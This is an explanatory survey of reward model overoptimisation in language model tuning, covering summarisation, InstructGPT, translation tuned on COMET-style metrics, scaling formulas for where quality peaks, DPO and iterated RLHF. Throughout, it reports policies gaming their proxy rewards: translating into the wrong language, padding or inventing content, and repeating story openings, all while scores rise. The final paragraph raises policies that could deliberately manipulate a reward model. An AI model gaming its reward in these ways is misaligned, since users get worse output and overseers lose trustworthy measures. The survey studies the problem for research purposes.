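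For the later summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers closely, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their choices. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The labellers were therefore reasonable substitutes for the researchers in judging summaries, although people with other needs might judge differently.

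Even so, the new labellers also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the reference summary, by 6.2 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale. The researchers looked at the 20 cases in a sample of 143 where the gap was at least 3 points. In 13, the reference summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information not in the article. The reference summaries were highlights from news websites, often written for people who had already seen the headline. The researchers concluded that the labellers' judgements were reasonable. Poor reference summaries may therefore explain some of the earlier preference for copied news sentences, but they do not explain why labellers and researchers disagreed so much about the Reddit posts.

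### Instruction following

In 2022, OpenAI tuned GPT-3 models to follow written instructions, such as requests to brainstorm ideas or rewrite a paragraph, and called the results InstructGPT. OpenAI tuned policies with different values of β and asked people to rate the answers. Ratings were poor with no penalty and at a β of 2, and were best at values around 0.01 and 0.02.

Even when there was no KL penalty, the developers restrained the policy by mixing in updates on ordinary pretraining text during tuning, which were meant to preserve the model's earlier abilities. These updates were evidently no substitute for the KL penalty, since ratings at a β of 0 were still poor.

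A stronger KL penalty did not substitute for mixing pretraining text into the tuning. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the largest model scored 64 before tuning, 44 after tuning without pretraining text, and 60 after tuning with it. The developers tried to prevent such losses in a 1.3-billion-parameter model by raising β to 2, a hundred times the default, without pretraining text. The losses remained, and the reward dropped sharply.

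Human ratings of the answers hardly changed with the amount of pretraining text. A developer who chose settings from those ratings alone could easily have missed the damage to reading comprehension. The value of β that people rate highest reflects only the prompts and qualities they were asked to judge, and other abilities may already be declining at that value.

The best range of β for InstructGPT, 0.01 to 0.02, may also be less precise than it looks, because halving β in the summarisation project increased the KL distance fivefold. If InstructGPT responded similarly, its KL distance at 0.01 could be several times that at 0.02. These values don't show that instruction following needs a weaker penalty than summarisation, since the reward scales may differ.

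### How precisely people can locate the peak

Human ratings are noisy, and the differences between settings near a peak are small. If one policy beats the human-written summaries 60% of the time and another 65%, a developer needs about 750 independent judgements of each policy to separate them by two standard errors. If the rates are 60% and 62%, the number rises to about 4,800. The data for the final summarisation reward models include 215 comparisons of human-written summaries with summaries from the policy at 9.4 nats, and 208 with summaries from the policy at 19.0 nats. A win rate based on that many judgements has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

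Collecting more judgements does not reduce the variation between training runs. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at very different KL distances. They also had people compare a Reddit summariser trained on 60,000 labels with one trained on 30,000, using 1,024 posts and three judges per post. The summariser trained on more labels won only 40% of the time. The standard error with that many posts is about 1.5 points, so random variation in which posts were chosen is unlikely to explain the result. The researchers thought noise had contaminated the results. They noted that training runs vary considerably and that having people judge several seeds is expensive.

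A gap of that size between two values of β could make the wrong setting look best. Stiennon and colleagues list one policy for each value of β they used with the early reward model. Repeating such runs takes a lot of compute, since tuning their 6.7-billion-parameter model once took about 320 GPU-days. The evidence that both extremes give poor results is much stronger than the evidence for exactly which setting is best.

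Summary length makes the rise before the peak harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that the tuned models converged to the longest length allowed. For the main comparison, the researchers corrected for this with a regression that predicted labellers' choices from which two policies were compared and the ratio of their summaries' lengths. With lengths set equal, the larger policy's win rate against human-written summaries fell from 70% to 65%. The published sweep of β has no such correction, so part of the early improvement may come from policies writing longer summaries.

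Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) later rebuilt the summarisation pipeline with open Pythia models and found that larger models improved more. Their models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. But no sweep of β with human judges seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, so the human evidence for where the peak lies still comes from the two experiments above, the later of which dates from 2022.

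## Machine translation tuned on learned quality metrics

Learned quality metrics existed in machine translation before researchers began tuning translation models on rewards. The organisers of the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) collect human ratings of competing systems' translations, and other teams train metrics to predict those ratings. BLEURT predicts a rating from a translation and a human reference translation. COMET also takes the source sentence as input. Quality estimation (QE) models, such as COMETKiwi, need only the source and the translation, so developers can use them to tune a model on text that nobody has translated. Older metrics such as BLEU and chrF are not learned. BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with the reference, as ROUGE does for summaries, and chrF counts shared character sequences.

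A translation metric learns to predict a separate score for each translation, whereas a reward model fitted to pairwise preferences learns only score differences. Some of the scores are direct assessments, in which a rater scores the whole sentence, and others come from Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which an annotator marks each error and its severity. The scores therefore have a fixed zero point and are comparable across sentences. However, part of the metric's accuracy may come from recognising which sentences are hard to translate, which doesn't help in tuning. The rated translations also come from other people's competition systems, whereas the summarisation labellers compared samples from the reference policy itself. Competition systems presumably seldom produce output in the wrong language, so a metric may have learned little about such output.

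Pairwise training does not remove the problem. *RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to tell GPT-4o's translations of video subtitles from those of the smaller model it aimed to improve. The reward model picked GPT-4o's version 99.5% of the time. When the smaller model was tuned on this reward, its score kept rising, but the gap in quality, as judged by GPT-4o, first narrowed and then widened. The tuned model had begun to translate text that was not in the source.

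### Rising reward and falling quality

*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough study of the problem with QE rewards. It tested all 12 combinations of two base models, three QE reward models and two language groups. The base models were LLaMA-2-7B, a general language model, and NLLB-200-1.3B, a translation model covering 200 languages. Each was trained first on translated sentence pairs, then on untranslated sentences with one of the QE models as the reward. The QE models were COMET-QE-DA, trained on direct assessments; COMET-QE-MQM, the same model with further training on MQM ratings; and UniTE-MUP. One language group paired English with German and Chinese, and the other, which had a tenth as much translated text, paired Ukrainian with English and Czech.

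The main training method, reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT), applies best-of-n sampling in repeated rounds. In each round, the model translates 1,024 sentences eight times each, then trains to imitate the highest-scoring translation of each. LLaMA went through 10 rounds and NLLB through 20.

When COMET-QE-DA was the reward, it rose while BLEURT fell in three of the four combinations of base model and language group. In two of these, BLEURT rose before falling, so a developer could have stopped near the peak. In the third and worst case, it fell from the start. The test results for NLLB on the Ukrainian and Czech group show how far BLEURT fell. RAFT+ is the repaired version of the method.

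| NLLB, Ukrainian and Czech group | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning on the reward | 71.2 | 59.4 | 39.5 |
| RAFT, COMET-QE-DA reward | 73.6 | 41.4 | 20.7 |
| RAFT+, COMET-QE-DA reward | 79.3 | 65.9 | 49.8 |
| RAFT, COMET-QE-MQM reward | 73.9 | 51.9 | 33.0 |
| RAFT+, COMET-QE-MQM reward | 78.6 | 65.6 | 48.8 |

COMET scores did not reflect the damage. Plain RAFT raised the average COMET score in all 12 settings, including the four where BLEURT fell. For Czech to Ukrainian with the COMET-QE-DA reward, COMET rose from 57.3 to 73.8 while chrF fell from 25.7 to 10.3. He and colleagues inspected the output and found severe problems with translations in the wrong language. They suspect that COMET and the COMET-QE reward are so similar that both fail to penalise this error.

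Averages across languages also hid differences between translation directions. In the same run, English-to-Ukrainian translation improved on all three metrics while the other three directions collapsed.

The reward model scored two bad translations of one Chinese sentence above the correct English one. The correct translation, a heading about the rule for drinking Red Label whisky, scored 2.84. A German translation scored 4.58, and an English version that added five invented rules, such as never drinking alone, scored 5.60. He et al. sorted the common failures into translations of implausible length, including repetitive ones, and translations in the wrong language, including copies of the source.

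Both kinds of error were infrequent early in training and surged late, which is unsurprising given how RAFT works. Suppose one translation in a thousand has an error that always earns the highest score, and each round teaches the model to reproduce the selected translations exactly. The chance that at least one of eight samples has the error is 0.8%, so that becomes the error rate after one round. The rate is 6% after two rounds, 40% after three and 98% after four. Real fine-tuning changes the model more slowly, but an error can still look negligible until shortly before it appears in most translations.

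### Optimisation pressure without a KL penalty

He et al. used no KL penalty, so how far the model moved depended on the number of rounds, the number of samples per sentence, the sampling temperature, the learning rate and the choice of checkpoint. They plot quality against reward and training time, not KL distance, so their curves don't show the distance at which quality peaked. In the idealised case where each round reproduced the selected translations exactly, ten rounds of best-of-8 would amount to best-of-8¹⁰ (about a billion), for which the usual formula gives a KL distance of 19.8 nats. The real distance could be very different.

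RAFT also responds to errors differently from the penalised objective because it uses only the ranking. A bad translation that wins narrowly enters the training data just as one that wins by three points does. The penalised optimum depends on the size of the margin. If the starting model produced padded translations like the whisky one a thousandth as often as correct ones, the two would become equally common at a β of about 0.40. At a β of 1, the padded ones would still be about 60 times rarer. A KL penalty might well have delayed the collapse, but nobody tested this in these experiments.

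The other training method was minimum risk training (MRT), which samples several translations and shifts probability among all of them according to their scores. He et al. applied it to NLLB on the German and Chinese group, using COMET-QE-MQM as the reward. The reward rose while quality fell, and MRT gave no meaningful improvement. RAFT had gained 7.7 BLEURT points with the same base model, languages and reward. Whether a reward model helps can therefore depend on the training method, even when its errors are the same.

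Their fix was to add two simple checks, one that identifies the language of each translation and one that compares its length with the source. Any translation in the wrong language, or with a length ratio outside the range typical of that language pair, gets a reward of minus infinity, so RAFT never selects it. With these checks the worst runs recovered, as the table shows. In one setting the reward went down while BLEURT went up. MRT used the same checks with a penalty of one point for a detected error, and its training still failed to converge stably.

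The checks cannot catch every error. With UniTE-MUP as the reward for NLLB on the German and Chinese group, BLEURT fell slightly below its starting value under plain RAFT and slightly further under RAFT+. He et al. suspect other kinds of error there, and say that invented content is hard to detect.

Professional translators then compared LLaMA's translations before and after RAFT+, for English and Chinese. They judged the tuned model's translation better or equal in 92.5% of cases into Chinese and 87.3% into English, a generous measure because it counts every tie as a success. The translators did not rate the collapsed models, so the evidence for the collapse is BLEURT, chrF and the researchers' reading of the output. That is enough to identify a model that answers in the wrong language, but it is much weaker evidence about the milder declines.

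### A fall in BLEU that judges did not confirm

It is unclear how far to trust a second metric, because in an earlier experiment one fell without a matching fall in human ratings. Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) used BLEURT as the reward in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*. They trained models to translate German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese into English, then generated ten candidates per sentence and adjusted the model to favour the candidate with the highest BLEURT score over the one with the lowest. Their loss also has no KL term.

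BLEURT rose for all four languages, but BLEU fell for three of them. The drop was about one point for German and Russian, but Japanese fell from 28.8 to 20.8, which looks severe by the standards of translation research.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then compared the models for the three languages where BLEU had fallen, mostly by checking each translation against the reference. The BLEURT-tuned model won 23% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 17% on coverage (how much of the source's content survives). On adequacy (relevance of meaning), it won 24% and lost 22%. The two models were even on fluency. Shu and colleagues conclude that tuning on BLEURT tends to improve adequacy and coverage.

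The data support that conclusion only weakly. There were at most 150 comparisons per pair of models, so the coverage result is about 35 wins and 26 losses, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time. On Japanese, adequacy went slightly the other way, with 26% wins and 29% losses. Models tuned on smoothed BLEU did better against the baseline on adequacy than the BLEURT-tuned models, although the BLEURT-tuned models had a small lead when workers compared the two directly. The ratings do show that BLEU fell a lot without a comparable fall in quality that people could see.

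Shu and colleagues also examined 40 translations where BLEURT had risen sharply and BLEU had dropped. They judged 25 to be better than the baseline's version, 10 about the same and 5 worse. Usually the tuned model had used a word closer in meaning to the reference. In one example, the reference described scientific achievements as "recent", the baseline used "modern" and the tuned model used "latest". BLEU doesn't count synonyms as matches, so it doesn't measure this kind of improvement.

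A fall in a second metric therefore shows only that the two metrics disagree, and someone has to read the translations to find out which is wrong. In the NLLB runs, two metrics of different kinds both fell a long way, and the output was visibly broken. In the BLEURT experiment, only the word-matching metric fell, and the changed words were mostly good ones. BLEURT still isn't a safe reward in general. Shu and colleagues found that changing only a surname could shift its score a lot, and He and colleagues point to another team whose tuning on BLEURT also spread errors that scored well.

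### Reinforcement learning since 2025

More recent projects mostly use GRPO, which samples a group of translations for each sentence and rewards each according to how it compares with the group. They face the same ambiguity. *Translation with Thought* (2026) reports that BLEU fell rapidly when COMET or COMETKiwi was the only quality reward. It attributes the fall to vague paraphrases and words copied from the source, and adds BLEU to the reward. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern on news text translated from English to Chinese. Over three rounds of tuning, BLEU fell from 33.3 to 30.1 while COMETKiwi rose from 69.6 to 71.9. They interpreted this as a sign that the model was exploring freely at the level of meaning. The scores alone don't establish either interpretation. When Li and colleagues added predicted BLEU to the reward, the final model did better on both metrics, so the gain in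 COMETKiwi at least did not require a loss of BLEU. However, BLEU is no longer an independent check once it is part of the reward.

Even the newest metrics have serious errors that a model can exploit. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an English sentence about gymnastics that the model should translate into Chinese. A Korean translation scored 97.9 out of 100 on the xCOMET metric. On MetricX, which runs from −25 (worst) to 0 (perfect), a Chinese translation with an invented extra clause scored −2.05, and an English paraphrase scored −3.08. In some languages, models tuned on such rewards drifted toward repeating the source. The team's remedy extends the approach of RAFT+. It gives any translation in the wrong language −25 and adds a term that rewards translations whose words match up with those of the source, which penalises omissions and additions.

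The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) also modifies the reward, combining xCOMET with a language model's ratings. It adds a penalty for repetition because output became repetitive late in training and risked collapse. *R1-T1* (2025) raises the concern that COMET's continuous scores, used as a reward, may destabilise the updates and degrade performance.

### KL settings in translation

Several of these projects, among them *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) and *RIVAL*, do include a KL penalty. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.01 and still needed the extra reward terms. That value is not comparable with a β for PPO, because GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. The penalty is therefore 0.01 standard deviations of reward per nat of KL, or 0.1 for 10 nats. They also put the KL estimate in the loss, where Tang and Munos showed that it does not act as the intended penalty.

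Sweeps of β are rare in translation. Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, ran one with the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB. The reward averaged COMETKiwi with a measure of how similar the source and the translation are in meaning. They report the best score on chrF++, a variant of chrF, at each setting:

| Target language | β = 0 | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 |
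|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 51.14 | 51.03 | 51.23 | 51.14 |
| Traditional Chinese | 19.20 | 18.59 | 18.97 | 18.77 |

β made almost no difference, and the researchers conclude that training only small adapter layers, with the main weights frozen, held the model close enough to its starting point. That is plausible, but the table can't establish it. A best score shows how high a run got and not whether it declined afterwards, so a run with no penalty could reach the same peak and then collapse. The highest β was also mild, at half a standard deviation of reward for 10 nats.

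A model's best score can miss a later collapse. Tibetan gained 3 points at its best checkpoint in the main experiment, but in a longer run of 10,000 steps it fell below 2.0 chrF++ without early stopping. The researchers attribute this to GRPO's normalisation. When all the translations in a group have nearly the same reward, dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns meaningless differences into large updates. Adapter layers did not prevent this. The sweep did not include Tibetan, so it is unknown whether a stronger KL penalty would have helped.

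Garcia-Estrada and colleagues collected human ratings on 50 pairs for each of four languages. Annotators preferred the tuned model's Traditional Chinese 68% of the time and the original model's 8% of the time. They had no significant preference for Turkish, Bengali or Polish, where chrF++ had risen by less than 2 points. Scores for different values of β in the sweep differed by less than 0.7 points, so human judges would probably not have noticed those differences either.

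### Metric interference

The choice of evaluation metric therefore matters. In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use "metric interference" to mean evaluating a model with the metric that shaped its output, or with a related one. They studied two cases without reinforcement learning. In one, a metric selects the training data. In the other, minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, the system samples several translations and outputs the one that the metric scores highest when the others serve as references.

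The effect was stronger for MBR. When a 7-billion-parameter translation model used COMET to pick from 20 English-to-Chinese candidates, its COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4 while its chrF score fell from 43.2 to 39.8. Pombal and colleagues also found that COMET rose by almost 2 points on average for individual sentences whose chrF had not changed. Without interference, a gain of that size would suggest that people prefer the new system about 95% of the time.

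Switching to another learned metric only partly solves this. Selecting by BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, though by less, probably because learned metrics share training data and designs. COMET scores were inflated relative to human ratings too, so chrF's tendency to undervalue good paraphrases doesn't fully explain the problem.

The clearest case comes from the 2024 WMT competition. Tower-v2, a system that used COMET to pick its translations, came first in all 11 language pairs in the automatic ranking but not in the human one. The organisers had based the automatic ranking on the average of MetricX and a version of COMETKiwi, so two metrics that played no direct part in picking the translations still overrated the system.

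Pombal and colleagues tried to correct the scores with a model that predicts COMET scores from those of several other metrics, fitted on translations free of interference. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the human ranking of systems, corrected and uncorrected COMET both scored 0.828 for comparisons involving Tower-v2. Among the strongest systems, the corrected score did slightly better, at 0.685 to 0.678. A version fitted on many systems, with only reference-based metrics as inputs, did better, at 0.866 for all comparisons.

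The same figures show why a good independent check is hard to find. MetricX and xCOMET agreed with human judgements no better than COMET did, at 0.822 and 0.820, even though COMET was the metric being optimised. chrF, which is much less closely related to COMET, reached only 0.596. Some researchers now combine several kinds of evidence. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) selects translations with one QE model, evaluates them with five reference-based metrics, and adds human ratings for English to Japanese.

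## Fitted curves that predict the height and position of the peak

The human experiments on summarisation and instruction following tested only a handful of penalty strengths, too few to draw the whole curve of quality against KL distance. Gao and colleagues collected far more points by using a gold reward model in place of people, then looked for simple formulas to fit them. If such a formula holds beyond the data it was fitted to, a developer could measure quality at short KL distances and calculate where the peak will be.

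### The experiment

The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which also supplied the prompts. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the 100,000 labelled pairs and kept the other 10,000 for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using both best-of-n and PPO, and recorded the gold score during optimisation.

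All scores were shifted so that the starting policy averaged 0, and the gold scores were scaled to a variance of 1. The gold score R therefore measures the gain over the starting policy in standard deviations.

Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty, because Gao and colleagues found that a penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. Without a penalty, the KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

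### Two formulas and their peaks

With d = √KL and two fitted constants, a and b, the formulas are:

- best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

Each method has its own constants, because PPO covers much more KL distance than best-of-n for the same gain or the same decline.

The best-of-n curve peaks where its derivative, a − 2b·d, is zero. This is at d = a/(2b), where the height is a²/(4b). (One caption in the paper labels the maximum score a/(2b), which is actually the position of the peak.) For reinforcement learning, the derivative is a − b·log d − b, which is zero at d = exp(a/b − 1). At that point a − b·log d equals b, so the height is b·d.

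The constants cancel if we measure d and the gain relative to their values at the peak. When d is c times its value at the peak, best-of-n achieves a fraction c(2 − c) of the peak gain, and reinforcement learning achieves c(1 − log c).

| d relative to the best | KL relative to the best | Gain kept, best-of-n | Gain kept, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 0.71 | 0.5 | 91% | 95% |
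| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.41 | 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

Under the second formula, a run that stops at half the best distance keeps 85% of the peak gain, and one that stops at twice the best distance keeps 61%. The same figures apply roughly to half and twice the best number of steps in Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty. Going too far by a given factor loses more of the gain than stopping short by the same factor. This doesn't hold for equal differences, since going 50% too far keeps 89%, slightly more than stopping 50% short. Ratios are the more useful comparison because developers usually try values of β that differ by a factor.

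The asymmetry can be larger when expressed in terms of β. In the summarisation project, halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 raised the KL distance from 3.8 to 19.0 nats, which multiplies d by 2.2. If the peak were at 3.8 nats, halving β would keep 44% of the maximum gain, whereas if it were at 19.0 nats, doubling β would keep 81%.

The curve predicts the best distance, but not the β needed to reach it. In theory, β equals the slope of the proxy score against KL distance at the optimum, so it could be calculated from a formula for the proxy score. Gao and colleagues could not find a formula that fitted well. The proxy scores eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, but they varied enough that straight lines extrapolated poorly. A developer who knows the best distance therefore still needs trial runs to find a suitable β.

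### How well the formulas predict

The strongest evidence is for best-of-n. Gao and colleagues chose that formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores accurately. This was a modest extrapolation, because sixty times as many samples increases d by only 30%.

They tested the reinforcement learning formula less strictly, because they had chosen it after seeing complete runs. They fitted it to the early part of each run and compared the extrapolation with the rest.

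That formula also cannot be right near the starting policy, where its slope is infinite but the actual gain is proportional to d. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes the slope, but Gao and colleagues found that the new formula extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried a power law, d(a − b·d^γ), which needs a third constant. The best fits had a small γ, which makes the power law almost the same as the logarithmic formula.

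Neither formula comes from a theory of reward model errors. Gao and colleagues suggest that random noise in the proxy explains why a is smaller than the slope of the proxy score, and that b mostly reflects answers unlike the proxy's training data. Both explanations are plausible, but the fits don't test them.

The curves are also averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave very differently. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" from 10 samples, which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and from 30,000, an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The proxy score rose throughout, while the gold score fell and then recovered.

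### Reward model size, data and policy size

Larger proxies gave higher peaks. For best-of-n, both a and b changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could fit every proxy with the same a, and only b fell as the proxies grew.

Small changes in b move the peak a long way, because its position depends exponentially on a/b. If a is three times b, the peak is at 55 nats. If a larger reward model then lowers b by 10%, the peak moves to 106 nats and the best gain rises by 26%. A KL limit that suits one reward model may therefore be much too strict for a better one.

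More comparisons also helped, though the constants followed no clean trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over 2,000 comparisons lowered the test loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, where guessing gives 0.693. A single pass over 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to do much better than chance, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may be peculiar to their setup, because other internal results contradicted it. They also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same test loss withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on.

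The size of the policy mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion one because it started from a higher gold score, but both peaked at nearly the same KL distance. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same for both. If this holds generally, a developer could locate the peak with a small policy and use the result for a large one. But Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, and note that other trends might appear with more sizes.

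### Direct preference methods

Some methods tune the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). It takes the score that the formula for the best policy implies, β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant, and puts it into the usual pairwise loss. If people preferred y₁ to y₂, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β log[π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)] − β log[π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)] ).

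Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that quality peaks even when there is no learned score for the policy to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data, using seven values of β. They tested DPO and two variants, IPO, which replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared loss, and SLiC, which replaces it with a hinge loss. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the ones in the dataset.

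With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL distance increased. Runs with a weak penalty often peaked after only a quarter of the data and then declined. At the same β, IPO stayed closer to the reference model and overoptimised less. Correcting for summary length changed the curve but did not remove the decline.

The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL distance. But the best-of-n formula, which is a quadratic in d, has a shape that fitted about equally well, so we can't tell from these data which formula is right. Their predictions differ past the peak. At twice the best d, the reinforcement learning formula predicts that 61% of the peak gain remains, while the best-of-n formula predicts that none does.

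Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to comparisons that leave much of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three answers and the data contain two contradictory comparisons, one preferring the first answer to the second and one the reverse. The DPO loss is then lowest when the probabilities of the first two answers have changed from their reference values by the same factor. The loss doesn't depend on their total probability, so training can shift nearly all of it to the third answer, which appears in neither comparison, without raising the loss.

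Model size mattered more here than in the experiments with PPO. At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference than the 6.9-billion one. It also began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the larger model overoptimised less. This may still be consistent with Gao and colleagues' results, because the policy in DPO also serves as the reward model. A larger policy is therefore a larger reward model too, and larger reward models overoptimised less in both of their methods.

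A newer experiment is harder to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' results. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tuned Qwen3 models to write stories with an online form of DPO. At each step the policy wrote two new stories and a judge model picked the better one, while a separate 32-billion-parameter gold model rated the results. When the judges reasoned before answering, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130, the 4-billion one at about step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end of the run. Training steps may correspond to different KL distances for different policies. But in Gao and colleagues' runs the larger policy covered less KL distance per step, so the disagreement may be real.

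The same project also tested five values of β, from 0.1 down to 0.002, with a judge that answered directly. The weakest penalty gave the best gold rating, so either the best β was below the tested range or the runs were too short to reach the peak. Raychev and colleagues decline to infer a safe KL distance from these runs, partly because their records contain only smoothed KL values.

### Repeated rounds of labelling

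A developer can also move the peak by collecting new comparisons on the tuned policy's answers, training a new reward model and tuning again. Gao and colleagues extend their formula to this case with two assumptions. Each round has the same a and b, and the distances d add up across rounds. If k rounds each cover d/k, the total gain is

R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

The extra term, b·d·log k, is the benefit of relabelling. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = k·exp(a/b − 1), with a height of b·d. Both are k times their values for a single round, so four rounds would give four times the best gain at sixteen times the KL distance. The formula stops holding when there are so many rounds that each covers only a very short distance, and Gao and colleagues did not know where that limit lies.

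Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 410-million-parameter policy. The instructions came from AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulating human feedback. In each round, they added preferences on 1,000 instructions, trained a 70-million-parameter reward model, and then trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001). They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

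In the first round, the gold score fell below zero beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances if the policy restarted from the original supervised model each time. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Training only on the latest comparisons also gave a large improvement without more data, so part of the benefit came from labelling the tuned policy's own answers. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

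The setup closest to the formula's assumptions did worst. Each round continued from the previous policy, so distances accumulated, and the average gold score was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to the policy's answers becoming less varied after prolonged tuning. Scores improved steadily under a compromise that started each round partway between the previous round's starting and final policies, but the worst runs did not recover.

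The rounds went well past the peak, so this is not a clean test of the formula. The single-round formula also predicts a loss beyond 7.4 times the best KL distance, and repeating such a round would add to the loss. Relabelling therefore does not remove the need to stop each round in time, unless the policy restarts from the reference.

### A KL budget that grows with log M

How much further can a policy safely move when its reward model has more data? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose an answer. Let M be the number of comparisons and K the KL budget, the greatest distance the policy may move. Their theory assumes that the gold scores of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and that each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The gain then cannot exceed

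σ √( 2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)} ).

The K in this limit comes from the square-root rule, which says that no policy can gain more than σ√(2K). The logarithm comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Nothing is known about the rest, so the data can at most identify the best of those 2pM answers. The highest of N normal draws is about σ√(2·log N) above the average, and setting N = 2pM gives the logarithm.

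Aouad and colleagues also show how to approach this limit. They take √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which uses about M comparisons and reveals the full ranking. For large M and K, this gives a gain within a factor of about √2 of the limit. They conclude that K should grow in step with log(pM). Ten times as many comparisons would therefore justify raising K by only 2.3 nats. If every answer were relevant, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons would raise the limit on the gain by 11%.

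To test the theory, they used an open reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model. A fixed 4-billion-parameter policy wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. Each proxy then chose among n answers to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and they recorded the highest average gold score for any n.

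This peak score closely followed √(log M). For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The first two are hard to tell apart because √(log M) is almost linear in log M over this range. Statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies but not for the smallest. The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels, and when the researchers reweighted the sampled answers by e^(r̂/β) instead of using best-of-n.

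These fits support the prediction for the height of the peak. They don't test the budget rule, which would require showing that the best K also grows with log M. The theory assumes an ideal proxy that gives each answer its expected gold score based on the comparisons, so raising the budget past log(pM) stops helping but never lowers the expected gain. The risk of falling quality comes from reward model errors, which the theory leaves out.

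The budget also cannot be used directly for PPO. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool and trained no policies. With 1,000 comparisons, log M is 6.9 nats. In the simulations by Wolf and colleagues, first-round policies trained on about that many comparisons kept a positive gold score up to about 200 nats. The rule may still describe how quickly a suitable budget grows with more data, but showing that would require repeating the experiments with trained policies.

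### From a gold model to people

None of these projects fitted its curve to human ratings. The constants a and b describe how a particular proxy diverges from a particular gold model, and for several reasons their values would probably be different if the curve were fitted to human ratings.

The gold model and the proxies are similar kinds of model, and Gao and colleagues warn that their errors may be correlated. If both overrate the same bad answers, the gold score keeps rising as the policy produces more of them. A curve fitted to the gold score would then tend to place the peak at too large a KL divergence. In the riddle above, the gold model rated the pothole answer slightly higher than "A sponge", so a person would consider the policy overoptimised on that prompt when the gold score was at its highest.

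The story-writing experiment has a clearer example: in one configuration, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of the policy began with the same line. Readers who saw several of these stories would probably penalise the repetition, but the gold model was unlikely to, because it judged stories one pair at a time and was trained on votes on Reddit stories written by people. Raychev and colleagues also had another model check the gold model's preference for policies trained by judges that answered directly. The second model agreed with the gold model in only 42 of 80 comparisons.

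Gao and colleagues say that their experiment leaves out a second source of overoptimisation, the gap between what labellers choose and what people want. They also warn that the curves may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

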